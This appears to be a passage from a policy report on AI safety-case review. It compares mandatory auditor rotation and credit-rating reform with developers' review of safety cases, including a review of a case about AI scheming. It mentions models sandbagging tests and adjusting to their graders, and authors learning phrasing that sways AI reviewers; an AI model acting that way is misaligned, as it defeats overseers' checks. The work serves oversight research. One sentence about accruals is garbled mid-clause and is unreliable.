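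A company may keep one audit firm for at most ten years. Member states can shorten this period, or extend it to 20 years if the company holds a public tender and to 24 if it appoints a second firm to audit jointly. In exceptional cases, the national supervisor can add two more years. The outgoing firm must give its successor a file of relevant information and may not audit the company again for four years.

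The rule also covers the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. A partner must step down after seven years and stay off the audit for three, according to Accountancy Europe (2022), though countries can set a shorter limit. The Netherlands chose five years.

The United States requires a new audit partner every five years but has never required a new audit firm. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) reports that the US audit regulator considered requiring firm rotation but dropped the idea in early 2014 under political pressure.

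Supporters of rotation expect a new firm to look at the accounts with fresh eyes, and the outgoing firm to be more careful if it knows a competitor will soon examine its work. Opponents reply that the new firm does not know the company's systems and will miss things in its first years. Changing only the partner loses less knowledge because the team, files and methods stay, but for the same reason it may bring a less fresh view.

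### What Italy learned

Italy has the longest experience with mandatory rotation. A 1975 law introduced it, and by the mid-1980s it applied to all listed companies. A company appointed its audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. In 2006, Italy replaced the renewals with a single nine-year term and added a six-year limit for partners.

Researchers can rarely observe an auditor's mistakes, so most studies look for warning signs in the accounts, usually abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and they include items such as unpaid invoices. Managers have some discretion over them. If accruals are larger than the company's business seems to justify, the auditor may have let managers make the results look better than they were. This evidence is indirect and much weaker than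 a second reading from the same chimney, as in Gujarat.

In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) measured the cost and quality of Italian audits. A new firm worked 17% more hours than normal in its first year but charged 16% less. Its later fees were higher than normal and more than recovered the discount. The outgoing firm charged 7% more in its final year, though there was no sign that it worked less carefully. The quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change, while the new firm was learning, than in later years.

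A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013), found a similar pattern but explained it differently. It used accounts from 1985 to 2004, when audit firms still had to win renewal every three years. Auditors were more cautious in their last three-year term than in the first two. The researchers had predicted this, because an audit firm that can no longer be reappointed has less reason to please the company.

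If early audits are worse because the auditor doesn't yet know the company, longer terms would help, but if they are worse because the auditor hopes for renewal, the remedy is a fixed term with no renewal, which could be short. An auditor in year seven has both more knowledge and less to gain from leniency, so we can't separate the two explanations using the accounts alone. The extra hours in the first year do suggest that auditors have to spend time learning about the company.

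Suspensions by Italy's stock market regulator provide evidence closer to actual mistakes. The regulator suspends partners it suspects of not applying auditing standards properly. Between 1992 and 2004, 58% of these suspensions concerned auditors in their first three-year term with a company, and the share fell in each later term. If every audit firm had stayed for nine years and the risk had never changed, the first term would have accounted for about a third. Some firms left earlier, which makes first terms more common than later ones, but most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years. Suspensions were rare, so the percentage is based on few cases.

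The Italian results are mixed. *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (2012) controlled for differences in fees and found that earnings quality improved after companies changed audit firms.

### A new firm or a new partner

Horton and colleagues separated the effects of partner rotation and firm rotation using Italian data from 2006 to 2012, when both were mandatory. A change of partner was associated with a 26–36% reduction in abnormal accruals and similar warning signs, while a change of firm brought no measurable further improvement. Investors seemed to agree, since share prices followed reported profits more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm.

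One explanation is that a new firm also brings a new partner, but the loss of knowledge cancels the benefit. Another is that partner rotation works only because firm rotation is coming. A partner who takes over from a colleague may prefer not to expose the colleague's mistakes, because that would embarrass the firm, but hiding them is riskier if a competitor will soon read the files. Horton and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation. They cite a 2018 study of the United States, which has partner rotation without firm rotation, that found no improvement from changing partners. That fits the second explanation, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

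The two limits can also interfere with each other. If the first partner serves six years of a nine-year engagement, the second has only three, which is hardly enough time to learn the company. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, which summarizes a 2026 study of Italy, describes this shorter term as an unintended consequence of combining the rules.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found nearly the reverse of Horton's result. Federsel examined key audit matters, the issues that European auditors must report as most important. A new firm brought a fresh look at these issues, while a new partner had limited influence, perhaps because audit firms standardize their work. The two findings are compatible if a new firm raises different issues but does not yet know enough to assess them accurately.

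Evidence from after the EU reform is also mixed. According to EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, Mnif and Bouassida (2026) compared the accounts of European listed companies before and after the reform and found fewer signs of manipulated profits afterwards. But longer relationships between auditor and company were associated with better audits, contrary to the rationale for mandatory rotation. The reform also restricted what other services auditors could sell and strengthened companies' audit committees, so the overall improvement is weak evidence about rotation. *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), a review of research on mandatory changes, concludes that firm rotation seems to have limited or negative effects on quality, while partner rotation may be the more balanced solution.

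The case for changing audit firms is therefore weak, and the costs are better established than the benefits. Changing audit partners looks more promising, but perhaps only where an outside firm will eventually check the work.

### Errors in the first year, and who is left to choose

The Dutch study by de Jong and colleagues reports a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, based on opinions from a survey of auditors, companies, supervisors and users of accounts. Of the roughly 170 people who answered the relevant question, 57% agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year, and 18% disagreed. One respondent wrote that an auditor needs three years to understand an organization properly.

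De Jong and colleagues also examined the annual reports of 114 Dutch listed companies from 2012 to 2016, 74 of which changed audit firm. They tracked seven possible signs of a strict or independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion or a late report. Six had no statistical relationship with rotation. The seventh, a profit warning or a write-down of assets, was less common in the outgoing firm's last year, which could mean departing auditors were less demanding.

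Competition for well-known clients may make a new auditor's first year worse by lowering fees. Among the companies in the main Dutch share index, the median audit fee fell by 6.6% in the first year with a new audit firm, while at other companies it rose by 0.9%. The new auditor may then have less money for the work when there is most to learn.

Rotation also needs enough firms to rotate among. In 2011, four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had more than 85% of the market for these audits in most EU countries. A large company that must leave one of them has at most three realistic choices, and fewer if one of those three already sells it services that would compromise an audit. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) finds that the number of auditors and firms has since declined significantly and that the market is still concentrated.

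### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities, then chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that rated strictly could lose the business to a more generous one.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this suspicion. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that had issued the ratings. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

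In 2010, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agencies. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to study a system in which a public or self-regulatory body would assign the agencies. The SEC then had to adopt that system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

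The SEC's staff issued its report in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared assignment with changing how rating agencies earn money and with expanding an existing program that gives other agencies access to the information the hired agency sees. The staff recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss all three options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before any decision. The SEC did not adopt the assignment system.

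Assigned ratings would also have lacked the quick checks that helped make the Gujarat scheme work. An engineer could check a pollution reading within days, while a rating on a 30-year mortgage bond may take years to prove wrong. Assigning agencies removes their reason to please the issuer, but it doesn't give them a reason to be accurate. Safety cases are closer to ratings than to pollution readings, since a claim that a system will not cause a disaster may stay untested until one happens.

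### What carries over to AI reviewers

Gujarat's auditors could find out the truth with standard equipment, and the new audit system gave them an incentive to report it. An AI reviewer that approves the false premise in the Knight Capital example has probably misjudged the argument. Random assignment and better pay would not correct that, so the 81% reduction can't be used to predict how many persuasive but false arguments a new AI review system would catch.

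It is more relevant to the people who set up the AI reviewer. A developer who chooses the reviewing model, its instructions and its rubric can look for a lenient reviewer much as a Gujarat plant did, and can do it faster because trying another model takes minutes. An outside body could make those choices instead. The next section covers who pays the reviewers of safety cases.

The repeat readings would transfer most directly to AI safety cases. An independent team that never reviews safety cases could rerun a random fifth of the tests in each one, without saying which. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, and the threat of being caught might discourage them. It would not check whether the results justify deployment.

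A human auditor can't forget ten years of work with a company, but a developer can easily start every review with a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of the author or earlier drafts. When a company changes audit firm, both sides start again, but using a fresh copy doesn't remove the author's familiarity with the reviewer. An author who has learned which phrases make a model more likely to approve an argument can use them on every copy, and all the copies share the same errors.

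Replacing one copy of a model with another is therefore a weaker change than replacing the audit partner, since a new partner is at least a different person. Switching to a different model from the same family is perhaps closer to changing partners, and switching to another developer's model closer to changing firms. In the experiments on rewritten papers, switching developers removed far more of the score gain than switching models within a family. But there are few developers to choose from, just as there are few large audit firms.

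Lost knowledge should be a much smaller problem for AI reviewers than for human auditors. An Italian audit firm spent 17% more hours in its first year with a client, while a model can read the whole file on a system before it starts. Some knowledge never reaches the file, such as which team tends to report problems late, and a new AI reviewer would lack it just as a new auditor does. New human reviewers of safety cases would have as much trouble as new auditors, so a panel could replace its members one at a time to keep some experienced reviewers.

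A handover can make the new auditor's view less independent. Respondents to the Dutch survey most often asked for better documentation in the handover file, but one objected that an elaborate handover defeats the purpose of having a new firm. When the new reviewer is a model, the developer can control exactly what it reads. The developer could give it the system description, raw results and incident records first, and hold back the previous reviewer's opinion until the new reviewer has written its own. Someone would then have to compare the two opinions so that the previous reviewer's unresolved objections aren't lost.

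Models have no careers to protect, but a developer can still replace a strict reviewing model with a more lenient one. Gujarat's plants lost the power to dismiss their auditor, and Italy abolished the renewals that gave auditors a reason to please their clients. A similar rule for AI would fix the choice of reviewing model before the developer submits a case and forbid replacing the model because of its verdict. It is unclear whether a model would also review more carefully if told that a rival will check its work. The o3 experiments suggest that some models adjust to what they believe about their graders, but those experiments did not test reviewing.

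## Who reviews safety cases for frontier AI in 2026

No frontier AI developer appears to use held-out or rotating reviewers to approve its safety cases. None of the arrangements that developers have made public includes such reviewers, but companies don't publish all their internal procedures, so one of them may use them privately.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a summary of company policies, shows that in-house bodies usually make the decision. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, councils inside the company review and approve the response plan. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of its board. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The same bodies review one case after another, so the writers can learn what satisfies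 these reviewers.

Outsiders are becoming more involved in reviewing safety arguments. Independent researchers have reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's new guidelines for training runs.

| Arrangement | Is the approving reviewer separate from those who helped draft? | Who chooses the reviewer? | Does the reviewer change? | What does the author learn? |
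|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Google DeepMind's case | The reviewers were separate, but had no power to approve | The reviewers chose the case themselves | One team did one round | The full critique |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic decides, and METR commented on the 2025 draft | Anthropic | METR returned in 2026 | Full comments |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Partly, since senior leaders approve but a research leader is among them | OpenAI | No, the approvers hold fixed posts | A full dissent report and any veto |
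| Auditors under the White House accord | No rule announced | The companies | No rule announced | No rule announced |

### Six outsiders and a published case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included a false premise about human oversight. The six reviewers came from a volunteer-style policy taskforce at Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from the nonprofit SaferAI. They had no say in whether Google DeepMind used the model, and their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model's documentation.

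The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then examined the case's scope, wrote its own description of the system, identified four ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

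Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If the first claim is wrong, the safety case fails even if every test result supporting the second is correct.

Barrett and colleagues found problems with Google DeepMind's safety case before they reached its argument. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't specify whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, or what would cause the case to lapse. The last omission is serious because the company has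 commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks.

The case also doesn't define "severe harm". The reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Their Knight Capital example doesn't meet that definition, since the firm lost about $460 million. The CrowdStrike outage does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so the premise still has a counter-example.

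CrowdStrike's outage happened because one faulty change had privileged access and the ordinary controls failed. An AI that wanted to do damage could submit the same kind of change. Google DeepMind could reply that the outage was an accident, while its safety case is about deliberate sabotage, but the outage would still be evidence against that narrower premise.

The reviewers also checked the support cited for the premise. Google DeepMind had labelled this support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people. A reviewer who checked only that every claim cites some support would have accepted the premise.

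One counter-case is that the tests are narrow and less independent than their number suggests, and that Google DeepMind did not prove the model wasn't deliberately doing badly on them (sandbagging). Another is that overseeing an AI differs from overseeing an employee, because an AI works faster and produces more than people can check, and its copies can all fail in the same way. A third is that testing a product is not enough without also checking the organization that builds it, as aviation and nuclear power already do.

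These findings show that a fresh team can discover serious problems in a polished document, but they don't show how many of the objections would hold up after a reply, because the review covered only one round. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counters the authors' bias toward their own conclusion but may also produce weak objections. It also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Google DeepMind intended. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

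### What one fresh review costs

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, which together comes to roughly 78 working days, or four person-months. If we assume a person-month costs $20,000, a figure that is not from the review, one fresh review costs about $80,000.

A second review might take less time. The team spent part of its time on background reading about safety-case methods, which were new to some members, and part on producing risk analyses and a system description that a developer could have supplied. But a review with the power to approve would need to go further. Barrett and colleagues do not list rerunning Google DeepMind's tests among their steps, and they did not have access to the company's internal records.

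In the design favored in the section on limited feedback, the author receives a full critique and a new reviewer then assesses the revised case. With three submissions, this would take three teams, 12 person-months and about $240,000. Industry-wide, ten cases a year with two rounds each would need 80 person-months, the work of about seven full-time reviewers, which any large developer could afford.

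Time and suitable people are harder to find. Three rounds at one day a week would take nine months. Reviewers working full time would need at least 13 working days per round, and probably more, because some steps depend on earlier ones and the group needs time for discussion. Barrett and colleagues expect commercial pressure for a faster cycle and leave open whether one is possible. Few people know both safety engineering and machine learning, and each review makes a team less fresh for the same author's next case.

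Checking a safety case for completeness first could save effort. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had worked closely with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A separate person could do that check before the held-out team sees the case. Telling an author that "severe harm" has no definition reveals almost nothing about what the held-out team might overlook, so feedback on completeness is much safer than comments on the argument.

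### OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new abilities bring new complexity.

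Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The documentation must cover how training discourages misbehavior and how the company contains the model and monitors it during training. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Approval then takes three steps:

1. Once the training team has finished the safety case, another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
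2. The training team responds to the dissent report.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

The dissent report is a good idea because it makes finding flaws somebody's job. But the dissenter is a colleague of the people whose work they criticize, and the training team can answer the criticism or reword its argument before the senior leaders decide. In effect, the dissenter judges drafts, though with unusual independence, and the senior leaders are the reviewers who give approval.

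Those leaders are closer to being held-out reviewers if they don't read the case until the end. They cannot stay held-out for long, because they hold permanent posts and will read the case for every run, and after a few vetoes the training teams will know what each leader objects to. A research leader may also want the run to go ahead, and may manage the people who wrote the case.

Giving each leader a veto makes the panel strict. In the model from the section on panels, a single reviewer rejects 10% of sound cases and approves 10% of flawed ones. Three such reviewers, each with a veto and with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, would reject about 23% of sound cases and approve about 1% of flawed ones. Leaders of one company probably share more of their errors, because they see the same briefings and face the same deadline. At a correlation of 0.8, they would approve about 4% of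 flawed cases. These estimates assume one submission and honest reviewers, so they don't account for a leader who approves a case they doubt because the company needs the AI model.

OpenAI has tried to give senior leaders a reason to care whether their safety cases are right. The leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company counts this in performance reviews. The incentive depends on the company later discovering that a case was wrong.

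The guidelines also address one gap in Google DeepMind's case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all affected runs. According to Bu, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them in the following weeks.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

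On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety with voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. At that meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance with the accord by January 31, 2027. The December list of companies names SpaceX in place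 of xAI, its AI business. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Because each company hires its own auditor, it presumably selects and pays that auditor too. Neither report mentions a rule against this, a limit on how long an auditor may stay, or protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding. Factories in Gujarat also selected and paid their own auditors before the experiment there. An AI company may still choose a demanding auditor, for instance to reassure customers, but the accord doesn't require it to.

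The auditors' task also differs from approving a safety case. An auditor might monitor a company's models without ever reading the argument for deploying them, and the announced commitments don't give auditors the power to stop a deployment. The board committee will review whether the company has kept its promises, and it could do this by confirming that an auditor exists.

Outside reviewers' access is a second worry. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The following month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, urged the company to keep that promise. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they expressed fear that the company might use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Wang had helped lead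 OpenAI's safety cases program. The letter gives only their side of the dispute and offers no evidence that auditors had already lost access.

OpenAI's guidelines require that auditors get enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but they don't specify who chooses the auditors. Anthropic said it edited its 2025 report mainly for clarity after METR's comments. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the final text how a reviewer who had never discussed the draft with its authors would have judged it.

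An auditor who has employee-like access and works alongside the developers can read raw logs and hear about problems that never reach the safety case, neither of which Barrett and colleagues could do. But the auditor will also see early drafts and give opinions on them, and so will no longer be a held-out reviewer. An audit organization could avoid this conflict by using two groups. One would work inside the company and verify the facts, and the other would have no contact with the authors until the case was finished and then decide whether to approve it.

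If the government supplied the reviewer, the company would no longer choose its own, but that wouldn't guarantee independence. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. An administration that has announced an agreement with AI companies may want that agreement to look successful.

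### How well models judge safety work

All the measures in this report depend on the reviewer being able to tell good safety work from bad. The evidence that AI reviewers can do this is weak.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

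With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is about as high as luck would usually produce. It is also the highest of several scores, which makes it more likely to be inflated by luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The rerun suggests that general progress in AI has not improved this kind of judgment. The below-chance score may be bad luck, or the model may tend to pick answers with some feature that experts regard as a weakness.

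Experts also disagree. If people match the labels only 77% of the time, some pairs may have no clear answer, and a model shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

Separating reviewers from the drafting of safety cases can keep their accuracy from falling, but it doesn't make them more accurate to begin with. Suppose half of all safety cases are sound, and a reviewer judges 60% of both sound and flawed cases correctly when the cases haven't been tailored to them. Out of 100 cases, the reviewer approves 30 sound ones and 20 flawed ones, so 60% of the approved cases are sound. If developers then learn to satisfy this reviewer every time, all 100 cases pass and only half of the approved cases are sound. Separation can bring that figure back to 60% at most. It could reach 77% with a reviewer who is 77% accurate, but would stay at 50% with one who guesses.

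Poor judgment also makes a reviewer easier to sway. In the two-error model, a judge who picks the better of two texts 60% of the time faces a typical difference in soundness of only 0.36 standard deviations of its own error. For a judge who is right 77% of the time, the difference is about 1.05. Choosing the best of 100 wordings adds 1.0 standard deviation of inflation even with a held-out reviewer, at a correlation of 0.4. For the weaker judge, that is nearly three times the difference it is trying to detect, while for the better judge the two are about equal. (This treats every pair as equally far apart and the experts' labels as correct.)

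Models do better when a review has explicit rules. Yu and colleagues got fairly good reviews from models in November 2025, using safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw an argument as boxes for claims, reasons and evidence, connected by arrows. A model can use such a diagram to find a claim with no evidence under it, but can't tell from the diagram whether a premise is true.

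The human review of Google DeepMind's case divides the same way. Two reviewers checked every element of the argument for logical gaps, which a model could probably help with today. Finding the CrowdStrike outage as a counter-example required knowing about real accidents and thinking to look there. Models have information about the outage, so a developer could use several of them to search for counter-examples and have people check the results. Because people can verify these suggestions, they are useful even if a model's overall verdicts are no better than chance.

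### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Some of the pressure to please a reviewer arises because a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough. A developer could instead publish a risk report, which estimates how dangerous a system is and gives the evidence on both sides without having to reach a favorable conclusion. Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk take this form.

The argument for the change is that nobody can yet make a rigorous safety case for a frontier model, as OpenAI comes close to admitting. A company that must produce one anyway will be tempted to overstate its evidence. A report in which the company admits a 3% chance of disaster would be more useful to a government than a safety case in which it claims the risk is negligible. If the report has no pass mark, its author also has less reason to keep rewording it until a reviewer agrees.

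Calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case changes little. A risk report that calls the risk "very low" and is used by a company to justify deploying its model makes nearly the same claim as a safety case. METR's 2026 criticism of an Anthropic report concerned this "very low" conclusion. Somebody also still decides how much risk is too much, and the author usually knows roughly where that threshold is.

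The reply is right about any report whose author controls the final estimate. A risk report would differ more if the company had to publish an outside reviewer's estimate next to its own and could not revise the text after seeing it. OpenAI's dissent report already includes an independent estimate of the risk, but the training team answers it before anyone decides, and OpenAI has not promised to publish it.
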